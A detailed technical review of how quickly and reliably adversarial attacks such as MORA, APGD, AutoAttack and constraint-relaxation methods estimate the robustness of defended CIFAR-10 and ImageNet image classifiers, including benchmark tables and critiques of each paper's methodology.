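L = cross-entropy of [ β · norm(Σ λ_m z_m) + (1 − β) · norm(z_E) ]

The norm function divides its input by the gap between the true class and the leading wrong class, and treats this gap as a constant when taking the gradient. Both parts then have a true-class margin of 1, so neither can saturate the cross-entropy or outweigh the other just because its values are larger. With two classes, this also keeps the loss at about 0.313 until the attack succeeds. The gradient still gives a direction, but the loss can't be used to track the search's progress.

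APGD couldn't use such a loss to decide when to halve its step size. MORA sets its steps in advance instead, and each iteration runs as follows:

1. Run every sub-model on the current picture and stop if the ensemble errs.
2. Calculate the weights λ_m from the logits.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the picture.
4. Take a sign step of size ε · (1 + cos(πi/I)), where i is the number of steps already taken and I is the total, then apply the projection and momentum as in APGD.

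MORA's step size starts at 2ε, reaches ε halfway through and ends near zero. Its iteration budget must therefore be set in advance, as with APGD.

The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the reweighted logits count. With β = ½ in the two-model example, the second sub-model starts with about 23 times the weight of the first in the gradient of L. Suppose the attack then lowers the second's margin to −0.5. Its λ becomes 0, but it still has about 12 times the weight of the first because it affects the ensemble's own output. With β = 1, only the first sub-model would count at this stage.

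Ignoring a sub-model as soon as it errs isn't always wise either. When the ensemble averages probabilities, lowering that sub-model's probability for the true class from 0.45 to 0.05 can still make the ensemble misclassify the image. The best balance depends on the image, so Yu and colleagues run the attack five times for 100 steps each, with β at 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, instead of using five random restarts of the same attack.

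Under summed logits, each sub-model's weight is 1 until that sub-model errs and 0 afterward. Reweighing therefore has no effect at first, and Yu and colleagues treat MORA with and without it as the same attack on these ensembles. By their formula, the two versions would differ once the first sub-model errs, but there is little reason to expect reweighing to help after that. A further drop in a fooled sub-model's margin lowers the ensemble's margin as much as an equal drop in any other, so setting the fooled sub-model's weight to 0 discards a useful direction, which only the (1 − β) part of the loss can restore.

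## Measured convergence speed on defended ensembles

Yu and colleagues tested MORA against five other attacks on 36 CIFAR-10 ensembles. These covered four defenses (ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS), each with three, five and eight sub-models and under all three combining rules. Every sub-model is a ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network. Trained models were available for ADP, GAL and DVERGE, but Yu and colleagues had to train the TRS models from the published code. The TRS ensembles classify only 68% to 73% of unchanged images correctly, compared with at least 89% for the others.

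The perturbation bound was 0.01 in ℓ∞ for pixel values from 0 to 1, or about two and a half levels out of 255. This is less than a third of the usual 8/255. At a bound of 0.02, MORA reduced the robust accuracy of most of the defenses to 0% or close to it, so the usual bound would have left little robustness to compare.

### Accuracy after 500 steps

PGD, C&W and MORA each got 500 steps per image, split into five runs of up to 100. The PGD runs used a fixed step size of ε/4 and differed only in their random starting points. MORA also used a different β, the share given to its reweighted logits, in each run. AutoAttack ran in full, which in the worst case meant almost ten times as many steps.

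Here are the results for two of the ensembles, as robust accuracy in percent:

| Ensemble | Combining rule | No attack | PGD | C&W | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, 5 sub-models | Averaged probabilities | 92.38 | 54.61 | 52.83 | 40.02 | 43.29 |
| DVERGE, 5 sub-models | Majority vote | 92.18 | 44.28 | 42.28 | 35.06 | 39.20 |
| DVERGE, 5 sub-models | Summed logits | 92.28 | 50.57 | 51.28 | 49.65 | 49.66 |
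| GAL, 8 sub-models | Averaged probabilities | 92.45 | 53.39 | 52.56 | 28.71 | 37.46 |
| GAL, 8 sub-models | Majority vote | 92.37 | 49.56 | 48.02 | 21.66 | 31.39 |
| GAL, 8 sub-models | Summed logits | 92.54 | 53.67 | 54.69 | 31.52 | 30.89 |

Yu and colleagues ran every attack five times and report standard deviations within 0.05 points, so randomness in the attacks explains almost none of these differences. Randomness in training could explain more, because each row describes one trained ensemble, and DVERGE in particular gives quite variable results from one training run to the next.

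The choice of attack changes which combining rule looks best. The five DVERGE sub-models appear most robust under PGD when their probabilities are averaged, the rule the defense's designers used. Under MORA, summing their logits is better by almost ten points. Summing logits also beat averaging probabilities under MORA for GAL with eight sub-models, but only by about three points.

Accuracy under PGD and C&W differed by at most 4.4 points on each of the 36 ensembles. C&W lowered accuracy more on 18 of the 24 that use averaged probabilities or votes, and PGD lowered it more on all 12 that sum logits. PGD and MORA differed by up to 27.9 points.

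These results also help explain why the published figures for DVERGE looked trustworthy. Yang and colleagues ran PGD for 250 steps on each of 1,000 images and took it to have converged, with an ensemble of five sub-models still classifying 55.72% correctly. After 500 steps on the whole test set, the figure was still 54.61%. They seem to have been right that more PGD would hardly help, but MORA then found adversarial examples for well over a thousand more images.

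The published figure for ADP with three sub-models was 29.12%. PGD with 500 steps lowered it to 5.98%, and MORA lowered it further, to 0.59%. A longer PGD run would therefore have made about 81% of the total correction on this ensemble, but only 7% on DVERGE with five sub-models.

### Steps needed to pass the other attacks

Yu and colleagues also plotted convergence curves, showing the two AutoAttack losses, APGD on cross-entropy and APGD on DLR, as separate attacks. On each plot they marked the number of steps MORA needed to beat every other attack's 500-step result. This is a fixed-target measurement, where the target is the final accuracy of the best competing attack.

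| Ensemble | Steps MORA needed | 500 divided by that | MORA after 500 steps (%) | Better of PGD and C&W after 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE-3, averaged probabilities | 7 | 71 | 25.77 | 40.17 |
| DVERGE-5, averaged probabilities | 8 | 62.5 | 40.02 | 52.83 |
| DVERGE-8, averaged probabilities | 10 | 50 | 55.68 | 58.25 |
| GAL-3, averaged probabilities | 213 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 8.13 |
| GAL-5, averaged probabilities | 14 | 36 | 17.45 | 35.52 |
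| GAL-8, averaged probabilities | 31 | 16 | 28.71 | 52.56 |
| GAL-3, summed logits | 412 | 1.2 | 0.52 | 10.01 |

Yu and colleagues give the speedup as "up to 60×" in one place and "up to 70×" in another. Both are fair as maxima, since the best ratio is about 71. The main text also claims that MORA needs "only up to 31 steps" to match the AutoAttack losses, which is true of the three ensembles plotted beside it (DVERGE-3, DVERGE-8 and GAL-8) but not of GAL-3. The abstract's phrase "orders of magnitude faster" fits the DVERGE results reasonably well but doesn't fit GAL-3 at all.

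GAL-3 is unusual because the standard attacks nearly break it. With summed logits, MORA took 412 steps to pass the best competing attack and ended at 0.52%. PGD and C&W both ended above 10%, and MORA is very unlikely to have stayed above 10% until step 411 and then fallen to 0.52% in the last 88 steps. The best competing attack was therefore almost certainly one of the AutoAttack losses, which must have ended close to 0.52% itself. GAL-3 with voting has no step count, probably because one of the AutoAttack losses finished below MORA's 0.87%.

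The AutoAttack losses can be far better than PGD at the same number of steps, and on a weak ensemble they can match an attack designed for ensembles. MORA's ratio of 1.2 on GAL-3 doesn't show that it was slow, because passing another attack that has broken more than 99% of the images requires breaking some of the hardest ones. With a target of 20%, the same curves might give a much larger ratio.

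The large ratios also depend on the choice of target, as they do wherever a curve is nearly flat. On DVERGE-5, the published result from 250 steps of PGD was 1.1 points above the result from 500. The two tests used different images and step sizes, but this rough comparison suggests that raising the target by a point could halve the number of PGD steps used in the ratio.

The speed ratio is also a poor guide to the error in the slower attack's final figure. On DVERGE-8, MORA overtook every other attack in 10 steps, a ratio of 50, but C&W's final figure was only 2.6 points higher than MORA's. On GAL-8, the ratio was 16 and C&W's final figure was 23.9 points too high.

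### What made MORA faster

MORA differs from plain PGD in several ways besides reweighing, and Yu and colleagues ran an ablation that added the changes one at a time. The results for GAL-8 with averaged probabilities show how much each change contributed.

The "PGD" in the main table matches the ablation's version with momentum, which left accuracy at 53.39%. The ablation added early stopping next, and accuracy was 50.53% before a cosine schedule replaced the fixed step size. The schedule lowered accuracy to 37.17%, further changes lowered it to 29.71%, and reweighing lowered it to 28.50%. Of the total drop of 24.9 points, the cosine schedule contributed 13.4 and reweighing only 1.2.

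Reweighing might have looked more useful if it had been added first, because order matters here, as it does when several attacks run in sequence. Still, an evaluator who kept PGD's usual loss and changed only the step size would have corrected more than half of the error on this ensemble.

MORA's schedule differs from PGD's in both the size of the steps and whether they shrink. With a step of ε/4, PGD needs eight steps to move a colour value from one edge of its permitted range to the other, while MORA's first step of 2ε can cover that distance. Over 100 steps, PGD's steps add up to 25ε and MORA's to 101ε. Running PGD with a constant step of 2ε would separate the two effects. Size may matter more, since Croce and Hein found models with masked gradients on which PGD did best with that constant step.

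On DVERGE-5 with votes, the ablation gives nearly the opposite result. PGD left 44.28%, and all the changes before reweighing, including larger steps and momentum, lowered that only to 43.87%. Reweighing then lowered it to 34.94%.

A likely reason is that the softened vote almost removes the confident sub-models from the ensemble's gradient. Changing the step size cannot restore their contribution, but MORA avoids the saturated votes by applying its weights directly to the sub-models' logits.

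The results with summed logits support this explanation. Summing logits avoids saturated probabilities but leaves the sub-models and their diverse gradients unchanged. For DVERGE-5, the gap between PGD and MORA is 14.6 points with averaged probabilities and 0.9 with summed logits, so almost all of it seems to come from the combining rule. For GAL-8, the gap narrows only from 24.7 to 22.2 points, so the combining rule explains little of it.

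Something else must slow PGD on GAL-8 with summed logits. MORA's reweighing can't be the main remedy, because under this rule it has no effect until a sub-model makes an error. The cause could be GAL's conflicting gradients, the small fixed steps, or both. AutoAttack reached 30.89% without any knowledge of the sub-models, so a general-purpose attack can overcome the problem with enough steps of suitable size.

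PGD came closer to matching MORA on TRS, whose training also smooths the loss, than on the other defenses. With averaged probabilities, PGD left accuracy 5.9, 3.2 and 2.1 points higher than MORA did on the ensembles of three, five and eight sub-models. With summed logits, the gap was at most one point. Smoother losses would explain these small gaps, but TRS also has much lower accuracy on unchanged images than the other defenses, so smoothness isn't the only difference.

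The ablation measures final accuracy, not speed. The most informative comparison for speed is with a version of MORA without reweighing, which Yu and colleagues included in their convergence plots. They report that it converged faster than full MORA at first but struggled to improve after about 10 steps, while full MORA kept improving.

On the DVERGE ensembles with averaged probabilities, MORA passed every rival within 7 to 10 steps, roughly the period when the version without reweighing was ahead of it. Reweighing therefore probably doesn't explain the 50-fold to 71-fold ratios, though it probably does explain why MORA went on to break more images.

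Large steps and momentum can't fully explain those ratios either, since APGD has both. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, and MORA's step size has shrunk by barely 1% after seven steps of a 100-step run. The main remaining difference between the attacks at that point is the loss, which MORA normalizes and computes partly from the individual sub-models.

For GAL-8, the plots and the ablation are harder to reconcile. If the version without reweighing stalled after 10 steps, it should have finished well behind, but in the ablation it finished only 1.2 points behind. The plotted version may differ in some detail from the one in the ablation, or "struggles" may refer to a small lag on this ensemble and a larger one on DVERGE.

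The ablation's final figures also differ from the main table's by 0.2 points on GAL-8 and 0.1 on DVERGE-5, which is more than the reported variation between repeated runs. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the two tables are therefore not worth interpreting.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Yu and colleagues designed MORA and also chose the settings for the attacks they compared it with. This is normal in papers that introduce an attack, but the other attacks might have performed better with different settings.

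PGD was run with a fixed step of ε/4. A different schedule improved it by 13 points on GAL-8, so the 53.39% in the main table reflects that step size more than PGD in general. Croce and Hein's own comparison was more favorable to PGD because it counted the best of six PGD settings on each model.

The main table also seems to use PGD without early stopping. On GAL-8, robust accuracy fell by 2.9 points between the version of PGD in the main table and the one just before the cosine schedule, and early stopping was introduced in between. Early stopping shouldn't change robust accuracy, so the earlier version probably counted only images that were still misclassified at the end of a run and missed some that PGD had broken earlier. This would make PGD look slightly weaker than it is, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the gap to MORA.

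MORA's five values of β give it a further advantage over five random restarts, because each value changes the attack's objective. The total number of steps is equal, and a rival could vary its own settings in the same way, but this test compares five versions of MORA with five repetitions of a single rival attack.

How much the variety of β values matters depends on the ensemble. Counts such as 213 and 412 exceed the 100 iterations in a single run, so the plots appear to place MORA's runs one after another. If so, MORA passed its rivals on DVERGE, GAL-5 and GAL-8 during its first run, before β changed. On GAL-3, it passed them in the third run when probabilities were averaged and in the fifth when logits were summed. The variety of β values may explain the two GAL-3 results, but it can't have produced the large ratios.

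The temperature is a setting that the rivals don't have. Yu and colleagues tuned it for MORA and tested how sensitive the results are to it. An attack with settings tuned for ensembles naturally does better on ensembles than one with default settings. It would be more convincing to fix the temperature on some defenses and then test it on others. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) follows that procedure for a related problem. It combines several minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful change to a picture, under limits of 4,000 to 12,000 queries. Its results distinguish the models used for training from held-out models. (The "ensembles" of its title consist of attacks and not of classifiers.)

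It is also unclear which attack Yu and colleagues mean by "C&W". In their overview, they describe Carlini and Wagner's method as restricting the search by regularization instead of projection, which fits the original attack, with its penalty on the size of the change to the input. But they ran "C&W" with five random restarts of 100 steps at a fixed ε, which is typical of PGD on the margin loss.

The results suggest that the C&W column came from PGD on the margin loss. The original 2017 attack, with 100 updates divided among many penalty weights, should have done very badly, but C&W stayed within 4.4 points of PGD everywhere and often beat it. The original attack with one well-chosen penalty weight could perhaps produce similar numbers. Until someone checks the code, the C&W column is weak evidence about how fast the 2017 attack converges.

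These objections don't invalidate MORA's own results. An unfair choice of baseline attacks can exaggerate how much faster MORA is, but it can't make an ensemble look less robust than it is.

### Where AutoAttack's longer run wins

AutoAttack has almost ten times MORA's 500 steps in the worst case, and yet MORA left lower accuracy on 28 of the 36 ensembles. AutoAttack won on seven, and they tied on one. The result depends heavily on the combining rule:

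| Combining rule | MORA lower | AutoAttack lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Summed logits | 5 | 6 | 1 |

AutoAttack's largest lead over MORA is 2.0 points, on GAL-5 with summed logits, while MORA leads by up to 9.7 points on GAL-8 with votes and by 9.0 points on ADP-5 with votes. On that ADP ensemble, PGD left 12.42% accuracy, AutoAttack left 10.13% and MORA left 1.17%, so AutoAttack's extra computation lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points compared with PGD.

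On ADP-5, an attack that wasn't designed for ensembles did even better. Composite Adversarial Attacks, in which Mao and colleagues search for a good sequence of existing attacks, left only 0.67% after at most 1,800 steps, not counting the search. But on ADP-3 with votes, it left 8.29%, more than AutoAttack's 6.13%. Its results vary too much between similar ensembles to justify relying on it alone.

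MORA also improves with a longer run. The multi-targeted version adds 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes, with β fixed at ½, for a total of 1,400 steps. It reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack, A3 and the composite attack did on 35 of the 36 ensembles. The exception is GAL-3 with summed logits, where accuracy was 0.03% under MORA and 0.02% under AutoAttack, a difference of one image in 10,000.

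The extra 900 steps lowered MORA's figure from 40.02% to 39.50% on DVERGE-5 with averaged probabilities, and from 28.71% to 27.44% on GAL-8. These changes are small compared with the gap to PGD, but they show that 500 steps of MORA hadn't found every adversarial example either.

On DVERGE-5 with summed logits, four attacks (multi-targeted MORA, AutoAttack, A3 and the composite attack) ended between 49.59% and 49.75%. With the same sub-models but averaged probabilities, they ended between 39.50% and 48.41%. An evaluator who ran only A3 would be off by less than 0.2 points with summed logits and by almost nine with averaged probabilities.

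### Ensembles with adversarial training

The large differences between attacks mostly disappear when the sub-models are robust on their own. Yang and colleagues added adversarial training to DVERGE by making adversarial examples for each sub-model separately and including them in the training. Yu and colleagues attacked these ensembles with a bound of 0.03, three times as large as before and close to the usual 8/255. PGD, C&W and MORA again had 500 steps.

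| Sub-models | Combining rule | PGD | C&W | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Averaged probabilities | 44.85 | 44.21 | 42.91 | 42.70 |
| 5 | Averaged probabilities | 42.40 | 42.51 | 41.05 | 40.85 |
| 8 | Averaged probabilities | 40.58 | 40.94 | 39.49 | 39.40 |
| 3 | Majority vote | 55.35 | 55.85 | 38.59 | 39.97 |
| 5 | Majority vote | 44.32 | 45.18 | 36.19 | 37.29 |
| 8 | Majority vote | 37.16 | 38.17 | 34.20 | 35.54 |
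| 3 | Summed logits | 44.69 | 44.24 | 42.83 | 42.70 |
| 5 | Summed logits | 42.22 | 42.63 | 41.00 | 40.92 |
| 8 | Summed logits | 40.33 | 41.14 | 39.53 | 39.50 |

When the ensembles average probabilities or sum logits, PGD ends only 0.8 to 1.9 points above MORA, and AutoAttack ends slightly below MORA on all six ensembles. Adversarial training usually makes a network less confident and its loss smoother, which would remove most of the reasons PGD fails. PGD then comes close to the best known result even with a fixed step of ε/4.

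Voting ensembles are again the exception. PGD ends 16.8 points above MORA with three sub-models, 8.1 with five and 3.0 with eight. Adversarial training can make the sub-models less confident, but an attacker who replaces the vote with a softmax at temperature 0.1 again multiplies their logits by ten. AutoAttack does much better than PGD, staying within 1.4 points of MORA at all three ensemble sizes.

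Yu and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles of this kind are less robust. Robust accuracy falls with ensemble size under every attack in the table, but the size of the drop under voting depends on the attack. Going from three sub-models to eight lowers robust accuracy by 18 points when measured with PGD, from 55.35% to 37.16%, but by 4.4 points when measured with MORA. Most of the apparent loss under PGD comes from its failure to break the three-model ensemble.

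The larger ensembles also classify more unchanged images correctly, from about 84% with three sub-models to almost 87% with eight. Yang and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off with five sub-models. Their ensemble that combined DVERGE with adversarial training was more accurate on unchanged images than one that used adversarial training alone, but it was easier to fool with white-box attacks that used larger perturbations.

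## Which attacks reach the answer soonest on single models

On the defended ensembles, PGD reached similar results with the cross-entropy and margin losses, while the AutoAttack losses sometimes did much better in the same number of steps. APGD also beats PGD on ordinary single models, but usually by less. On most of these models, one run of any reasonable gradient attack ends within a few points of the best known result, and attacks differ mainly in how much computation they need for those last few points.

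### APGD and PGD on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared the two update rules on 43 deterministic models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They gave every attack the same iteration budget and ran each one on cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. They tested six versions of PGD, with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, so the averages below use it for PGD.

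| Loss | PGD, average robust accuracy (%) | APGD, average robust accuracy (%) | Models where APGD beat all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42 | 49.46 | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 | 35 of 43 |

Replacing PGD with APGD lowers the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Keeping PGD but replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers it by 4.4 points. An evaluator who runs PGD on cross-entropy would therefore gain more from changing the loss than from changing the update rule.

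The choice of loss usually changes accuracy by about a point, but on a few models it determines whether the attack works at all, which these averages don't show. Croce and Hein report separate results for APGD on cross-entropy and on untargeted DLR for 39 of the models. Cross-entropy left accuracy 7.4 points higher on average, but the median difference is only 1.1 points, and on ten models cross-entropy did better. DLR had five random starts and cross-entropy a single run, so with equal compute the median would probably be even smaller. Six models account for about four fifths of the total difference. On one of them, accuracy was 89.48% after the cross-entropy attack and 0.49% after the DLR attack.

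The margin loss and DLR perform similarly on average. With PGD, they leave almost the same average accuracy, and with APGD, DLR leaves it 0.9 points lower. On one model, the margin loss left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures are less severe. Under ℓ2 bounds, they found only marginal differences between the losses.

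### AttackBench: 2,000 passes per image

In that test, Croce and Hein compared their own attack only with PGD. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare many attacks under the same conditions. It covers 102 implementations from six libraries and from the attacks' designers. Members of the AttackBench team designed several of the attacks.

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the model that counts every forward and backward pass, so the attack's code doesn't have to change. Once an image has used 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction for each further forward pass and a gradient of zero for each further backward pass. The attack can then keep running without crashing, but it can't make progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change to the image, because some attacks return their last image instead of their best one.

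The benchmark then scores each attack by how small its successful changes are. Let d be the size of the smallest successful change that an attack found for an image, and d* the smallest that any attack in the benchmark found. Let ε₀ be the largest d* in the test set, which is the bound at which all the attacks together break every image. The score, called optimality, is

optimality = Σ max(0, ε₀ − d) / Σ (ε₀ − d*)

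where both sums run over the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Cinà and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of areas under curves that plot robust accuracy against ε.

Suppose the smallest known changes for three images are 2, 6 and 10 levels, and an attack finds changes of 3, 6 and 12. Then ε₀ is 10, and the score is (7 + 4 + 0) / (8 + 4 + 0), or about 92%. The score is below 100% because the attack's change to the first image is one level larger than the smallest known. The larger change to the third image doesn't lower the score, because ε₀ is that image's smallest known change, so the image adds zero to both sums.

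The score covers every bound up to ε₀, whereas a published robustness number uses just one. It is also measured at a fixed budget of 2,000 passes, so it shows which attack is ahead at that point but not how soon it got there.

Cinà and colleagues averaged the scores over five CIFAR-10 models: one with no defense, one from certified training, one trained to have low confidence on altered images, one that masks its gradients, and one adversarially trained with a large amount of generated data. The table shows some of the ℓ∞ scores. AdvLib and ART are two of the libraries, and the averages for PGD, FAB and AdvLib's Carlini-Wagner are calculated from the five models' scores.

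| Attack and source of the code | Average | Gradient-masking model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD, original | 97.6 | 94.7 | 99.8 |
| APGD, original | 97.5 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 93.2 | 81.9 | 95.9 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 78.3 | 0.6 | 98.4 |
| APGD, ART | 77.5 | 76.0 | 63.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 63.0 | 81.4 | 94.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 62.5 | 57.9 | 81.1 |

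APGD's lead over PGD agrees with the results on the 43 models. The lead averages 4.3 points, but it is 11.3 on the gradient-masking model and 2.5 on the adversarially trained one. Cinà and colleagues note that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, which is consistent with the large effect of the cosine schedule in MORA's ablation.

The adversarially trained model is closest to what most robustness papers test. On that model, targeted APGD, FAB, PGD and AdvLib's Carlini-Wagner attack all score between 94 and 100. Changing the library makes a much bigger difference than choosing among these attacks. APGD falls from 98.4 to 63.5 in ART's implementation, whose default of five random starts uses up the budget.

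### What the limit does to the Carlini-Wagner attack

Most of the Carlini-Wagner implementations in these libraries default to 10,000 steps in each of several runs, one for each penalty weight. Cinà and colleagues reduced these settings to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes, which allows at most 1,000 steps. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, the optimiser usually needed about 1,000 steps to get close to its best result for a single weight. The limit therefore allows one run of that length or a rough search over several weights, but not both. ART's version made two forward passes for each backward pass, so it completed only about 640 updates.

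For someone limited to 2,000 passes per image, this is a fair test, and the ℓ∞ version of the attack is a poor choice. The test can't show how well the attack would do if it ran for its intended length.

The limit on passes doesn't explain all the low scores. AdvLib's version scored 0.6 on the model that learned to be unconfident, where it stopped on its own after about 307 forward and 306 backward passes, less than a third of the number allowed. The cause must be the shortened settings, the code, or a mismatch between the attack and that defense. The ℓ2 version in the same library averages about 82, so part of the problem is probably specific to the ℓ∞ version, which has to replace the largest change with a shrinking threshold.

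Scores around 60 also need caution. The version of APGD in TorchAttacks, another library, made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its recorded success rate on the adversarially trained model was 7.6%, exactly the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. By the definition above it should score about zero, but its average over the five models is 61. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack scores barely higher, at 62.5, so the bottom of this ranking may be of little use for comparing attacks, though the top scores don't have this problem.

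### Two versions of APGD on ImageNet

Two versions of APGD also scored very differently on ImageNet. AdvLib's version scored 97 under ℓ∞ and 95.9 under ℓ2, while the original code scored 39.1 and 36.2. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib defaults to DLR loss.

The loss alone is unlikely to explain DLR's 58-point lead, because cross-entropy does slightly better in other tests. On CIFAR-10, the same two versions score 97.5 with cross-entropy and 96.2 with DLR. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, Croce and Hein's APGD left 31.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with untargeted DLR. Cinà and colleagues don't report a test in which they changed only the loss. They mention that AdvLib is the only library that lets a fixed-bound attack use a different ε for each image in a batch. This difference could matter as much as the loss, because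 AttackBench tries different values of ε to find the smallest change. Someone who downloaded only the cross-entropy version would have concluded that APGD fails on ImageNet.

No attack in the benchmark scored 100% on average, so even the best one misses smaller changes that others find. Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, combines minimum-norm attacks, but its query limits are of the same order as AutoAttack's worst case, so such combinations help more with improving the answer than with reaching it sooner.

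### Leaving out attacks and images

The simplest way to get AutoAttack's answer for less is to run less of AutoAttack. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?* (2025), added its four attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted the average number of passes per image, forward and backward together. They used three adversarially trained models and one that masks its gradients. These are the ℓ∞ results for two of the four:

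| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy (%) | Passes | Gradient-masking: robust accuracy (%) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 71.4 | 196 | 35.7 | 142 |
| + targeted APGD on DLR | 67.8 | 1,440 | 24.4 | 629 |
| + FAB | 67.8 | 3,290 | 24.4 | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8 | 6,683 | 13.5 | 1,818 |

On the adversarially trained model, AutoAttack's first two attacks reached the final figure with 22% of the passes. Results were similar on the other two adversarially trained models. FAB broke at most one more image in 1,000, and Square Attack broke none. Melis and colleagues also switched random starting points and averaged gradients on and off, which changed the final result by about 0.1 points on these models.

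Without Square Attack, an evaluator would have reported 24.4% robust accuracy on the gradient-masking model instead of 13.5%. Melis and colleagues correctly conclude that FAB and Square Attack aren't worth running on models that don't mask their gradients, but low robust accuracy under Square Attack is one way an evaluator finds out that a model does mask them.

Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) also leaves out hard images, and it chooses starting directions based on those that have already worked. Better starting directions make each step more effective, but leaving out hard images only moves computation away from them. Liu and colleagues measured about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes overall, but these figures combine the two effects.

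### Constraint relaxation

Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), report a much larger saving. They consider two earlier methods too slow: A3 and AutoAE (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2023), which builds sequences of attacks automatically. Their attack lets the search temporarily leave the perturbation bound, then forces it back inside.

The attack first runs PGD and ranks the wrong classes by their probability. It then attacks the most likely ones in turn, for up to 150 steps each, using sign steps on the margin loss. The step size α starts at ε/2 and halves every 30 steps. Within each block of 30, the bound changes as follows:

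1. For the first 10 steps, the search may go as far as ε + α.
2. For the next 10, the normal bound ε applies.
3. For one step, the bound shrinks to ε − α, which pulls the picture back towards the original.
4. For the last nine, the bound is ε again.

With ε at 8 levels, the first block allows changes of up to 12 levels, then 8, then 4 for one step, then 8. The second block allows 10, 8, 6 and 8. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the picture to the true bound and checks whether the model misclassifies that copy, so every success it counts is valid. Varying the bound lets the search get around places where it would otherwise keep hitting the edge, as does the attack by Lin and colleagues, which penalises leaving the bound.

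The attack left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 defended models from RobustBench. On average, it needed 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes.

Relaxing the bound accounts for very little of that reduction in computation. On six models, Pan and colleagues removed the relaxation and kept all other settings. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points, leaving it within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's result. They don't give pass counts for this test, but the attack should need about as many as before. An attack that stays within the bound would therefore match AutoAttack with a small fraction of the passes.

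Part of the saving comes from skipping FAB and Square Attack, and part comes from restarting on fewer images. The attack has up to five restarts, but from the second onwards it continues only with images that the previous run brought within 0.05 of misclassification, measured by the margin loss.

The attack may skip even more work than its description suggests. On one CIFAR-10 model, 67.21% of the test images survive the attack, and the published algorithm should run at least 150 steps on each of them. Those steps alone would average 101 backward passes per image across the whole test set, but Pan and colleagues report 72. Either their program stops before 150 steps on many images, or their count omits some backward passes.

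The relaxation does seem to break some images that AutoAttack can't. On another model, the attack broke 18 CIFAR-10 test images that had survived AutoAttack, and missed none that AutoAttack broke. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 with 100 random seeds. It never broke ten of them, and it broke the other eight in 5% to 47% of runs, so its original failure on those eight was partly luck.

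### A loss that rescales the logits

A better loss can improve every step without skipping any images. Yu and Xu, who had also worked on MORA, looked for such a loss in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023) by studying when the cross-entropy gradient becomes inaccurate.

By one calculation, the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero once the highest logit leads the second-highest by more than about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. On one defended model, the leads were mostly between 5,000 and 25,000, so attacks using cross-entropy were bound to fail. On two others, the leads stayed below 10, but PGD still overestimated robustness, which Yu and Xu attribute to rounding errors.

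To test this, they multiplied the logits by a factor before each softmax so that the lead always equaled T, and treated the factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Rounding error and robust accuracy were both lowest when T was near 1. MORA's norm function sets the ensemble's lead to 1 in the same way, so this part of the ensemble attack applies directly to single models.

However, rounding is a doubtful explanation for models with small leads. When Yu and Xu repeated the test in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, plain PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy each time. If rounding had been weakening the attack, 64-bit arithmetic should have lowered that accuracy.

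Rescaling also changes the gradient in exact arithmetic, because it changes how much weight each wrong class gets. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true one, the three wrong classes get 84%, 11% and 4% of the weight. Rescaled to a lead of 1, the logits are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the weights become 63%, 23% and 14%, so the attack now pushes toward several wrong classes at once. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which PGD became stronger as the number of logits used in the gradient rose from three to all ten, though only by about a point.

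The proposed MIFPE loss is cross-entropy with the logits rescaled this way at every step. It adds almost no computation, and the paper reports that it usually beats cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR in 100-step PGD runs. The margin loss depends on only two logits and DLR on three, so both leave out most of the classes that MIFPE can use.

### One run instead of nine

Targeted APGD is the most useful part of AutoAttack on adversarially trained models, but it needs a separate run for each of nine wrong classes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to get the same result from a single run in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026).

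Their first version, Variant A, makes a small change to APGD. It computes the first gradient, before the main loop starts, with cross-entropy and all later ones with DLR. One gradient can matter this much because APGD's first step is 2ε, which moves nearly every colour value to an edge of its permitted range. Cross-entropy therefore determines the corner where DLR starts. Using DLR first and then cross-entropy did worse on all eight models where they tried it.

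Variant A+ adds a few steps near the start that push each image away from its tenth-ranked class, which on CIFAR-10 is the class with the lowest logit. After each step, the attack measures the share of images whose tenth-ranked class did not change. It switches to ordinary DLR at the first large jump in that share.

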